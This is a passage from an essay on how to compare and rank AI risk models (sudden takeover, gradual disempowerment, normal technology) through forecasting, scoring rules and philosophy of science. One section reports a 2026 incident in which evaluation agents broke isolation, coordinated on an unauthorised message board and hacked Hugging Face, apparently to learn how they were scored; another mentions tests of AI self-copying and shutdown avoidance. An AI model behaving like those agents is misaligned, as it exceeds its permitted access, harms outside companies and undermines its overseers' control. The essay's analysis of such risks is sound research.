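Normal technology ranks first in every column, but the order of the other two varies. Gradual disempowerment is often second closest and seldom closest, so it scores poorly when only the closest model gets credit. Sudden takeover is closest more often, but when it is wrong, it tends to be wrong about more things.

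Being closest is also a weak recommendation, since the closest of three models may still be far from the truth. And people have to agree on what closeness means before they can give these probabilities. Vassend accepts that practical purposes therefore partly determine which probabilities are reasonable. That fits the earlier case of two governments that needed different amounts of warning, but it means his proposal can't be used to decide how much each mistake should count.

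### Only one outcome to score

Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe this century a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. The century ends without a catastrophe. The first forecaster had given this outcome a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, so the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the second. Someone who started with even odds between the two should now favour the second by only 4 to 1. Someone who started out favouring the first by 9 to 1 should still favour the first, by 9 to 4.

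With rain forecasts, we could wait for more data. Suppose each forecaster repeated the same figure for 20 days and it rained on 4 of them. Each dry day would multiply the odds in favour of the second forecaster by 4 and each wet day would divide them by 4, so over the 20 days those odds would grow by a factor of 4^12, or nearly 17 million. The result about the nearest false model depends on this kind of repetition, but a permanent loss of control can happen only once.

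We would also have to wait the full century to get even the 4 to 1. If each forecaster had placed half of the risk in the first 50 years, the probability of surviving those years would be 0.6 for the first forecaster and 0.9 for the second, so survival would move the odds by only 3 to 2.

If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to give the first forecaster credit, which undermines the incentive to be honest. Someone who thinks extinction has probability p and reports q will face a penalty only if people survive, so their expected penalty is (1 − p) × q². This is smallest when q is 0, whatever p is, so a forecaster who cared only about their score would always say that extinction was impossible.

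Gradual disempowerment might leave people alive to do the scoring, though they still couldn't confirm that the loss of control was permanent.

### Risky predictions and available tests

Popper would have given credit for boldness, so perhaps we should favour the model that takes the greater risk. In *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness*, Vignero and Wenmackers (2021) examine this idea through the example of three stock market pundits. The first predicts the value of an index to within about 2%, the second predicts it to within about 20%, and the third says only that the market will fluctuate.

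Suppose each of the first two pundits gives equal probability to every value in a range and none to values outside it. The index lands just outside the first pundit's range and well inside the second's. Bayesian updating gives the first pundit's theory a probability of zero, even though it may have been much closer to the truth than the second pundit's. In the version that Vignero and Wenmackers draw, the true range of likely values is half as wide as the first pundit's and a twentieth as wide as the second's.

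They divide riskiness into informativeness, which is higher for narrower predictions, and conceptual novelty, which a theory has when it predicts kinds of things that earlier theories had no terms for. They don't count every improbable claim as usefully risky, because choosing the less plausible of two equally precise claims is just a worse bet.

How falsifiable a theory is also depends on which experiments we can do. For example, suppose a bag holds three marbles, either two black and one white or two white and one black. If we can only draw one marble at a time and put it back, we can become very confident about the contents but never certain, whereas we would be certain at once if we could empty the bag. Vignero and Wenmackers therefore suggest grading a theory's boldness by the most severe test available at the time, meaning the one we expect to count most heavily against the theory.

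The sudden takeover model is very informative about what happens after someone builds a superhuman system. Building one would test the model severely, but nobody can do that yet. On this account, the model is not very bold today, because the tests now available are not severe. It would become bolder if Barnett and colleagues turned out to be right that weaker systems will show partial failures.

Vignero and Wenmackers also rank theories by how much they leave open, from those that predict a single outcome, through those that give every outcome a probability, to the claim that anything can happen. They recommend testing the most definite theories first, because we can rule them out fastest if they are false. They state that such theories are not more likely to be true, or even closer to the truth.

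Such theories don't automatically have higher expected truthlikeness either. An added answer can move a theory closer to the truth or further from it, so adding one helps only if it is likely enough to be right.

With probabilities, even counting right and wrong answers is misleading. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Under one theory they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and under another they are 0.18, 0.51 and 0.31. The first theory gets one figure exactly right and the second gets none, but the second is closer to the truth. Vignero and Wenmackers conclude that we have to measure the size of the errors. For risk models, that requires knowing the true probability of catastrophe, which we are even less likely to learn than the outcome.

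### Degrees of truth for whole models

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) argues that giving probabilities to true-or-false statements works only in simple cases, and that elsewhere we should judge how true whole models are instead of treating them as either true or false. For example, general relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so at least one of them can't be completely true. But calling general relativity false would ignore how much it gets right.

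His other main example concerns the shape of the Earth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. This seems to imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, so there are no mountains. Ngo thinks we avoid the problem if we make exact claims about the model and separately say how well it fits the Earth.

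He thinks most scientific work consists of constructing good models, which Bayesian theory hardly discusses. He concludes that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it. This counts against confident optimists as well as confident pessimists.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of agents, agreed that Ngo had found real problems but thought that degrees of truth were a step in the wrong direction. Ngo had given the example of a friend who says humanity will be extinct in 100 years without having considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as human. Wentworth would treat the friend's meaning as an unknown quantity and give probabilities to its possible values. He said some of the uncertainty could remain even if we knew every physical fact, just as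 the temperature of a gas, in a standard statistical model, stays slightly uncertain even after we know the speed of every particle.

Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction. He argued that people think in vague concepts too, so vagueness isn't only a failure of communication. If the friend never considered uploading, there may be no hidden meaning to discover.

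Ngo later added that vagueness does not obey the laws of probability. If we gave "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of 0.8 because it is roughly right, we would have to give at least 0.8 to the claim that the Earth has no mountains. This is a strong objection to treating all vagueness as uncertainty, though stating how much unevenness "sphere" allows could avoid it.

Both approaches help somewhat with a claim like "people permanently lose control". If people keep a veto that they almost never use, Wentworth could ask how likely the claim is to cover this case, and Ngo could call the claim partly true. But Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth even in principle, so his proposal doesn't yet rank any models.

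### Theories that trade

Ngo's later attempt, *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* (2026), looks for degrees of truth in Garrabrant induction, a procedure designed to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet. Computer programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a statement is eventually proved, and the market price serves as the statement's probability. Traders that bet well become richer and have more influence on later prices. Ngo suggests that a trader's wealth is something like a degree of truth, and that the procedure might also work for predictions about the world.

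Traders resemble scientific theories in ways that ordinary Bayesian hypotheses don't. A trader can bet on only one subject, and several good traders can make money at once. New traders keep entering the market, so the truth doesn't have to be among the options at the start. But traders earn money only from new predictions, whereas Ngo thinks a theory also deserves some credit, though less, for explaining old evidence.

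He sees several problems with using wealth to measure truth. If a mostly true theory's money were split among ten slightly different versions of it, each version would be about as true as the original but only a tenth as rich. A trader also earns most by being right when the market is wrong, so an unconventional theory can become richer than a conventional one that is more accurate overall. One commenter added that the original construction allows almost any division of the starting budget, which makes it harder to treat wealth as a measure of anything.

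Now suppose two traders each have 100 coins. They give the same probabilities on every question settled before it is known whether a catastrophe happens, so they place the same bets and stay equally rich. They differ only about the catastrophe, to which one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2. If each trader divides their coins between catastrophe and no catastrophe in proportion to their probabilities, a contract that pays one coin if the catastrophe happens has a market price of half a coin, and so does a contract that pays one coin if it doesn't.

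If people survive, the pessimistic trader's 20 coins on survival become 40, and the optimistic trader's 80 become 160. The optimist is now four times as rich as the pessimist, which matches the 4 to 1 likelihood ratio. If catastrophe kills everyone, the pessimist is owed 160 coins, but nobody will be alive to pay them or to read the prices.

Until the two traders disagree about a question that gets settled, their relative wealth depends only on what they started with. If the designer had given the pessimist 100 coins and the optimist 25, the pessimist would still be four times as rich after a thousand settled questions on which they agreed. Starting wealth plays the same role as a prior, and the market can't correct it without such a disagreement.

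## Can the testable parts of a model stand in for the rest?

We can often test a risk model's early predictions, but nobody can yet test its predictions about the final outcome. If the early predictions come true, whether we should trust the rest of the model more depends on how the early and late parts are connected.

Suppose a model combines a near-term claim, N, with probability 0.5, and a long-term claim, F, with probability 0.1. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.05. If we then observe that N is true, the probability of the whole model doubles to 0.1, but the probability of F does not change. The model has become more probable only because N is now known to be true.

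Philosophers call this the tacking problem, because anyone can tack an unrelated claim onto a successful prediction. "It will rain on Tuesday, and AI will kill everyone in 2041" also becomes more probable if it rains on Tuesday. A failed prediction isn't evidence against the unrelated claim either. If N turns out false, we have to reject the combined model, but the probability of F is still 0.1.

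N can support F if the two share a cause. Let K be the claim that training tends to give AI systems strong goals of their own, and suppose we first give K a probability of 0.2.

| | Probability if K is true | Probability if K is false |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.025 |

With these invented figures, N still has an overall probability of 0.5 and F still has 0.1. But observing N now raises the probability of K to 0.36, which raises the probability of F to 0.16. Someone who thinks N is just as likely without K should leave F at 0.1. So we have to argue for the link separately, because observing N can't establish it.

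A correct prediction can also make the rest of a model less likely. Suppose a model predicts that governments will impose strict controls on AI developers and that people will lose control of AI anyway. Strict controls have a 50% chance of being imposed, and the probability of losing control is 6% with them and 14% without them. Seeing governments impose the controls then doubles the probability of the whole model from 3% to 6%, but lowers the probability of losing control from 10% to 6%.

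### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional AI company as its AI rapidly becomes more capable, and it contains many predictions specific enough to grade. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working out specific hypotheses in detail is valuable even if any particular one is unlikely.

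AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) grades the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, so that 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, for example, leading AI companies reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October. That took six months from publication instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

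The team then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, getting an overall pace of about 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average categories because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, while most of its uncertainty is about how capable systems will be for a given amount of computing power. This choice is reasonable, but it lowers the overall pace by at least ten percentage points. As with the three traits, the result depends on how we divide up the mistakes and how much weight we give each one.

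Some of the shortfall also came from the team revising its view of the past. The scenario includes estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and this category scored only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was at the start.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. But it had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. Dropping a prediction this far off would raise the average even if AI progress had not sped up.

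The August update also acknowledged some clear misses. The scenario has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the team saw no sign of this. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, adjusted his own forecast by assuming 75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the leading AI company would have an "automated coder", meaning a system it would rather keep than its human software engineers, by mid-2027. At 60%, this would happen in early 2028. Using the grade this way corrects the scenario's dates but assumes that events will follow the same course at a different speed.

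Three months later, the estimate changed again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect a system that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress.

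Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Both findings could be right, since one concerns the pace of research at Anthropic and the other the length of tasks at OpenAI, but then there is no single answer to whether *AI 2027* is on track.

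### What the grade leaves out

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, an AI system takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and some people keep control. The endings share a story until late 2027, so every prediction the team has graded so far belongs to both. Even if they all proved correct, we could not tell from them which ending to expect.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that the team can grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but nobody can grade the claim that a system was aligned until something goes badly wrong. The commenter hoped that research on the inner workings of AI systems would eventually provide a way to measure alignment.

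In the three-trait example, the grades mostly bear on S, whether capability rises abruptly. Using them to judge C, whether people permanently lose control, requires an argument that the two are connected. Rodriguez argues that if each AI system helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to check that each is safe. Suppose the sceptic from earlier, who gives S a probability of 0.3 and C a probability of 0.2, thinks people have a 34% chance of losing control if capability rises abruptly and a 14% chance if it doesn't. If the sceptic became certain of an abrupt rise, their probability for C would increase from 0.2 to 0.34. This is a large increase, but the probability is below one half, so the sceptic would still rank normal technology above gradual disempowerment.

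The forecasters' skill could be another link between the testable and untestable parts of a model. In 2021 Kokotajlo published predictions for the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. The exceptions included AI-generated propaganda, which mostly failed to appear. The writer is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, but if his assessment is broadly right, the record is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about what AI systems will be able to do next. It is a weaker reason to trust him about takeover, because extrapolating capability trends well doesn't require any view about what motives a superhuman system would have.

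People can also agree on the near-term numbers but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it notes that someone could expect human-level AI to take longer because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company founded by Barnett and colleagues. If both sides expect the same scores, the actual scores can't show which side is right.

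After the METR report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. This sounds like a near-term prediction about C itself, but twelve months from now people could disagree about whether his worry had come true. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that one reader replied by asking what would follow if we had already lost control three months ago. An OpenAI employee added that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

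### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expected a more gradual rise in capability, tried to find a better test in 2021. They wanted a question that they disagreed on and that would resolve before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end of the world looked too close for such growth to happen first.

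Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave a probability of less than 8% that an AI system could win a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. If we treat the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, a gold medal doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Four years without one would have favoured Christiano's by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. This asymmetry is fair because both thought a medal was unlikely.

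In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced that their systems had reached the gold medal standard. A commenter who was apparently Christiano had written on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that a credible public announcement would be enough to settle the bet. The market resolved to yes, and a reader of Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

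Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very abrupt rise in capability, from 30% to 50%. That would move the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he must have thought a gold medal was 7/3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. Since he gave a gold medal an 8% chance overall, its probability would be about 13% with a hard takeoff and 6% without one. By the same figures, four years without a gold medal would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

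He also said he would update less if a system won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, to which he gave a probability of less than 4%. The systems that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 solved five of the six problems but failed on the last, which is usually the hardest.

Christiano thought the bet provided little evidence about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, because it mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. One commenter thought updating by even a factor of two was far too much, and would have used about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did. Christiano replied that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another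 commenter, an Olympiad silver medallist, pointed out that in some years specialised solvers could earn most of the points without much general ability.

I think the low number is closer to right for the sudden takeover model as a whole. Yudkowsky won because he expected a surprising jump in capability to be more likely, which is relevant to S. The question did not cover whether AI systems acquire unintended goals or whether people can stop them. One reader said that by the time the bet resolved, they had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

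### Asking forecasters which questions matter

Two people who knew each other's views well needed a long debate to find one weak test. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has tried to find tests more systematically.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group's median was 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and how likely they would consider a catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no".

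Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On the participants' own figures, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

An invented example helps explain why such questions close so little of the gap. Suppose a concerned person gives "yes" a 50% chance, and would move their risk estimate from 20% to 30% after a "yes" and to 10% after a "no". A sceptic gives "yes" a 10% chance, and would move from 0.12% to 1% after a "yes" and to about 0.02% after a "no". A "yes" widens the gap from about 20 points to 29, although both people become more worried. A "no" narrows it to about 10. The sceptic expects the gap to shrink by 8 points, because they think "no" is much more likely, while the concerned person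 expects it to shrink by only 0.4. Each person's current estimate is the average of what they expect to believe later, so each expects any movement toward agreement to come from the other.

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So a good part of the disagreement may be about how soon AI could do such harm.

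The institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a way to generate better questions. An interviewer asks an expert to name an early event that would change their estimate of the risk, then asks what later event would matter most if the first one happened, and so on. The answers form a branching tree. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions. Eight other superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the collected questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

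A question is informative in this sense if a surprising answer is reasonably likely and would change someone's mind a lot. Learning that an AI system had secretly taken over a country would change almost anyone's mind, but it is so improbable that asking about it in advance is of little use. This method relies on estimates from only eight people, and it measures how much they say they would change their minds, not whether they would be right to. Someone who misunderstood how deception leads to catastrophe could find a question about deception very informative and update in the wrong direction.

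Neither method gives forecasters a reason to be honest about the final outcome, since nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger et al., 2021) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If each group expects the other to think carefully about the question, the best way to predict its answer may be to do the same. Karger and colleagues found that this worked about as well as scoring people against the outcomes on questions that did resolve. They then used it to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, which nobody can observe directly.

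This is less reassuring when a forecaster thinks the other group is mistaken. Suppose you believe the risk is 20% but expect the other group's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the squared difference from that median, you expect a penalty of about 0.03 for reporting 20% and about zero for reporting 2%. The method therefore rewards you for predicting the consensus. If everyone in both groups overlooks the same thing, they can all get excellent scores.

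The institute used reciprocal scoring in a large tournament in 2022. The median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The participants also predicted when an AI system would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. Both dates were too late, but the experts were closer. This implies that the experts are also closer on extinction only if whatever made the superforecasters underestimate progress in mathematics also made them underestimate the risk of extinction. It might have, if they generally underestimate AI. But a person can raise their forecast of AI's mathematical ability without changing their mind about what a very capable system would do to people.

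Agreement among forecasters is useful to a government that needs a single figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is close to the truth. If the concerned and sceptical groups had both moved to 5%, the gap between them would have disappeared, but both could still have been badly wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event that nobody was forecasting may also help distinguish between the models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the incident, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on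 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The incident bears mainly on G, whether AI systems acquire and act on goals their makers did not intend. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, which is closer to cheating on a test than to wanting power. How we define G determines whether this counts as a new goal or as a bad way of pursuing the assigned one, and so affects how much the incident supports the sudden takeover model.

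This case counts more strongly against the normal technology model than earlier cases of deception did. The model relies on engineers to catch unintended goals before they matter. Here the agents reached a real company, and one of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on failed to limit what the agents could access. But people discovered the attack within days, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably describe this as a failure that engineers will learn from. Barnett and colleagues could say that they had expected partial failures like this from systems too weak to take over the world.

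None of the published models gives a probability for such an incident, so we have to supply our own. Suppose the incident has a probability of 0.6 under the sudden takeover model and 0.4 under each of the other two. The odds of sudden takeover against normal technology would then rise by half, for example from 1:2 to 3:4. A critic could point out that in Yudkowsky's five-stage account, cleverer systems hide their intentions, whereas these agents attacked a company that noticed. If that lowers the probability under sudden takeover to 0.4, the incident favours neither model.

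Choosing these figures after the event makes it easy to exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a defender of sudden takeover would have counted any of ten kinds of incident as support, and each had a probability of 40% on that model and 20% on normal technology. If only one happened, it would double the odds of sudden takeover, but each of the nine that didn't happen would multiply those odds by 0.75. If the ten are independent, together they would reduce the odds to about 15% of what they were. To count the break-in fairly, we would need a list of possible incidents, with probabilities, written before July 2026.

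If the sceptic raised G from 0.5 to 0.6 because of the incident and left S and C unchanged, sudden takeover's expected distance would fall from 2.0 to 1.9, and the other two models' distances would each rise by 0.1. The gap between gradual disempowerment and normal technology would again change only if the sceptic also revised C. The incident gives little reason to do that, because people contained it.

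## Can simplicity, coherence or the lack of alternatives rank the models?

When observations can't separate two theories, people sometimes prefer one because it claims more, is simpler, fits together better or has no serious rival. Some of these are reasons to believe a theory, while others are only reasons to test it first.

### Popper's advice about untested theories

Popper thought we could often say which of two theories would be better before anyone had tested either. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he calls the standard for this "potential satisfactoriness". It favors the theory that tells us more, because that theory rules out more observations and could face harder tests. If it passed them, we would know more than if the less informative theory had passed its own.

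On the three-trait example, the complete models tie, since each rules out seven of the eight combinations. If we keep only the answers that the texts clearly support, sudden takeover consists of two claims, that AI systems act on unintended goals and that people permanently lose control. Together they rule out six combinations. Gradual disempowerment keeps only the second claim, which rules out four. Anyone who accepts both claims has to accept the second, so Popper's advice favours sudden takeover.

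For the same reason, sudden takeover can't be the more probable of the two. The sceptic from earlier, who gave unintended goals a probability of 0.5 and loss of control 0.2, would give the longer claim 0.1 and the shorter one 0.2. (The comparison ignores what Kulveit and colleagues say about *how* people lose control, which sudden takeover doesn't imply.)

The normal technology model rules out different futures, so this comparison doesn't cover it. If we count only claims that people can check in the next few years, it probably ranks first, because Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions about forecasting, persuasion and the world in 2027.

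Popper recommended bold, high-content theories because we learn most by testing them, not because he took high content as a sign of truth. His reason doesn't apply when nobody can test them. For practical decisions, he recommended relying on the best-tested theory, which doesn't help when the important parts of every theory are untested.

He explained simplicity in much the same way. Three observations can refute the claim that some points lie on a straight line, but it takes at least four to refute the claim that they lie on a circle. So the simpler claim is easier to test, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

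Simplicity can be evidence of truth when the rival theory is flexible enough to fit almost any result. If one theory predicts a result with certainty and another gives ten results, including that one, an equal chance, seeing the predicted result favours the first by 10 to 1. But this is a likelihood ratio, so it needs an observation about which the theories differ. Without one, we would have to judge simplicity by how briefly we can state each model. "Powerful systems get what they want" and "AI will spread like electricity" are both short, but how short a statement is depends on our vocabulary.

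Coherence has a similar limit. Suppose two witnesses each identify the culprit from ten suspects half the time, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If they independently pick the same person, there is a 90% chance that they are right. If one copied the other, the chance is only 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe worldviews as sets of views that support each other, and Yudkowsky describes his own ideas about AI as parts of one coherent worldview. But people adjust their beliefs to fit together, so agreement between one person's beliefs is more like agreement between witnesses who copied than between independent ones.

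### Trusting a theory because nobody has found another

String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, is also hard to test, because direct tests would need energies far beyond any existing particle accelerator. Many physicists trust it anyway. The philosopher Richard Dawid defended their attitude in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), using three arguments:

- Physicists have looked hard for another theory that unifies gravity with the other forces, and have not found a satisfactory one.
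- Earlier theories that physicists trusted for similar reasons turned out to be right. They predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for instance, and detected it in 2012.
- String theory explains things it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed it to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and later found that it included gravity.

All of these are supposed to show that few theories fit what we already know, which would make the one we have more likely to be right.

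Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger made the first argument precise in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). Failing to find an alternative tells us something about how many alternatives exist, and that number tells us something about the theory. Their main assumptions are, roughly:

1. The more alternatives there are, the less likely the theory is to make correct predictions.
2. The more alternatives there are, the less likely scientists are to find none.
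3. If we knew how many alternatives there were, the failure to find one would tell us nothing more about the theory.
4. The number of alternatives doesn't depend on how difficult the search is.

If we are also unsure how many alternatives there are, it follows that failing to find one makes the theory more probable.

The proof doesn't show how much more probable the theory becomes when scientists fail to find an alternative. Suppose it is equally likely that there are few alternatives or many, and the theory has an 80% chance of being right if there are few and a 20% chance if there are many. Its overall probability is then 50%. If scientists would find no alternative 90% of the time when there are few and 30% of the time when there are many, their failure raises that probability to 65%. But if the problem is so hard that they would find none 95% of the time when there are few and 90% of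 the time when there are many, it rises only to about 51%.

The no-alternatives argument doesn't apply to the three risk models, because each has at least two published rivals. It works better for a narrower claim, that nobody can make superhuman AI safe with current methods. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent many years looking for solutions and found none. Their failure is some evidence for the claim, but researchers had no superhuman system to study, so they would probably have failed even if a solution existed. Someone may also find a solution later, perhaps with help from better AI systems. Harms himself says that people who have only read Yudkowsky and Soares's book should not be as pessimistic as its authors.

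Narayanan and Kapoor's case for normal technology relies on something like Dawid's argument from past success. They expect AI to spread slowly because electricity did. The history of electricity is evidence about how quickly firms adopt inventions, but Dawid's argument needs a record of theories that people trusted before testing them and later confirmed. We have no such record for theories about superhuman AI.

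The biggest difference from physics is how much a new theory has to explain. A theory of fundamental physics has to agree with a great many precise measurements, so finding even one such theory is an achievement. A risk model has to fit the history of technology and a few years of experience with capable AI systems, which several incompatible models already do. Even in physics, Dawid's approach is controversial. George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in *Nature* in 2014 that physicists should not weaken the requirement for experimental tests.

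A lack of alternatives can be evidence that a model is true, but only if a serious search would probably have found an alternative. So far it doesn't favour any of the three models.

### Futures nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they could think of while failing to think of others that fitted the evidence just as well, including some that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that parts of the body sent particles to the reproductive organs, and that these particles carried the parents' traits to their children. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

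If scientists usually miss alternatives, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, as in the example where the theory's probability rose only to 51%.

In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains* (2021), Yudkowsky describes an alternative he missed in his earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would improve quickly. Yudkowsky had argued that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, and overlooked the duller possibility that developers could make rapid progress by using far more computing power. He still thinks his argument was right about what happens once systems are capable enough, but rapid progress from more computing power came first.

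Ngo concludes from this that the argument that AI will cause extinction needs an extra premise, namely that no other development will make its central ideas much less relevant. He says people should trust that premise less if they expect surprises. Yudkowsky accepts that another surprise may come before human-level AI, but says it is a mistake to count on one that happens to save us. He puts the chance of being saved by what he calls a miracle below 10%.

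Both points seem right, and together they leave the ranking unclear. If someone gives the three published models probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and then reserves 40% for futures nobody has imagined, the probabilities fall to 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30, and their ratios stay the same. The models' expected distances from the truth could change, depending on whether people keep control in the unimagined futures, but we can't tell from Stanford's argument whether they would.

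### Deep theories and obvious predictions

The conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky was also about unexpected explanations, on which Dawid bases one of his arguments. Yudkowsky relies on expected utility theory, which describes a decision-maker who chooses based on how much they value each possible outcome and how likely it is. He expects an AI system that can solve many new problems to plan roughly this way.

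Ngo asks for successful predictions made with the theory. He says that deep theories usually turn out to explain things nobody had thought to apply them to. His example is the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell-shaped curve. He would find it strange if a theory with so many implications for things we can't yet check had no new implications for things we can. He also says that people have often greatly overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they already had.

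Yudkowsky replies that expected utility theory makes correct predictions all the time, but they seem too obvious to count. For example, it predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from earning it. A critic will similarly dismiss evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy orgasms as common sense. He considers the Apollo programme much deeper evidence than any success in economics, because evolution shaped people to survive on the savanna and they also went to the Moon.

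According to Yudkowsky, natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general problem-solving we have. We already know what they did, so he sees no choice but to learn from old evidence. People who refuse will still make predictions about AI, using theories they haven't stated.

Old evidence can support a theory if rival theories made that evidence less likely, but here they mostly did not. For example, someone who sees AI as a normal technology also expects people to look for loopholes. The Apollo programme is good evidence that intelligence works in unfamiliar settings, but it is little evidence about whether developers can control the goals of a trained AI system.

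Ngo's concern about hindsight is also easy to justify. Suppose a theory's defenders would find a way to make it fit nine out of ten possible results even if it were false. Learning that they made it fit the actual result then favours the theory by at most 10 to 9.

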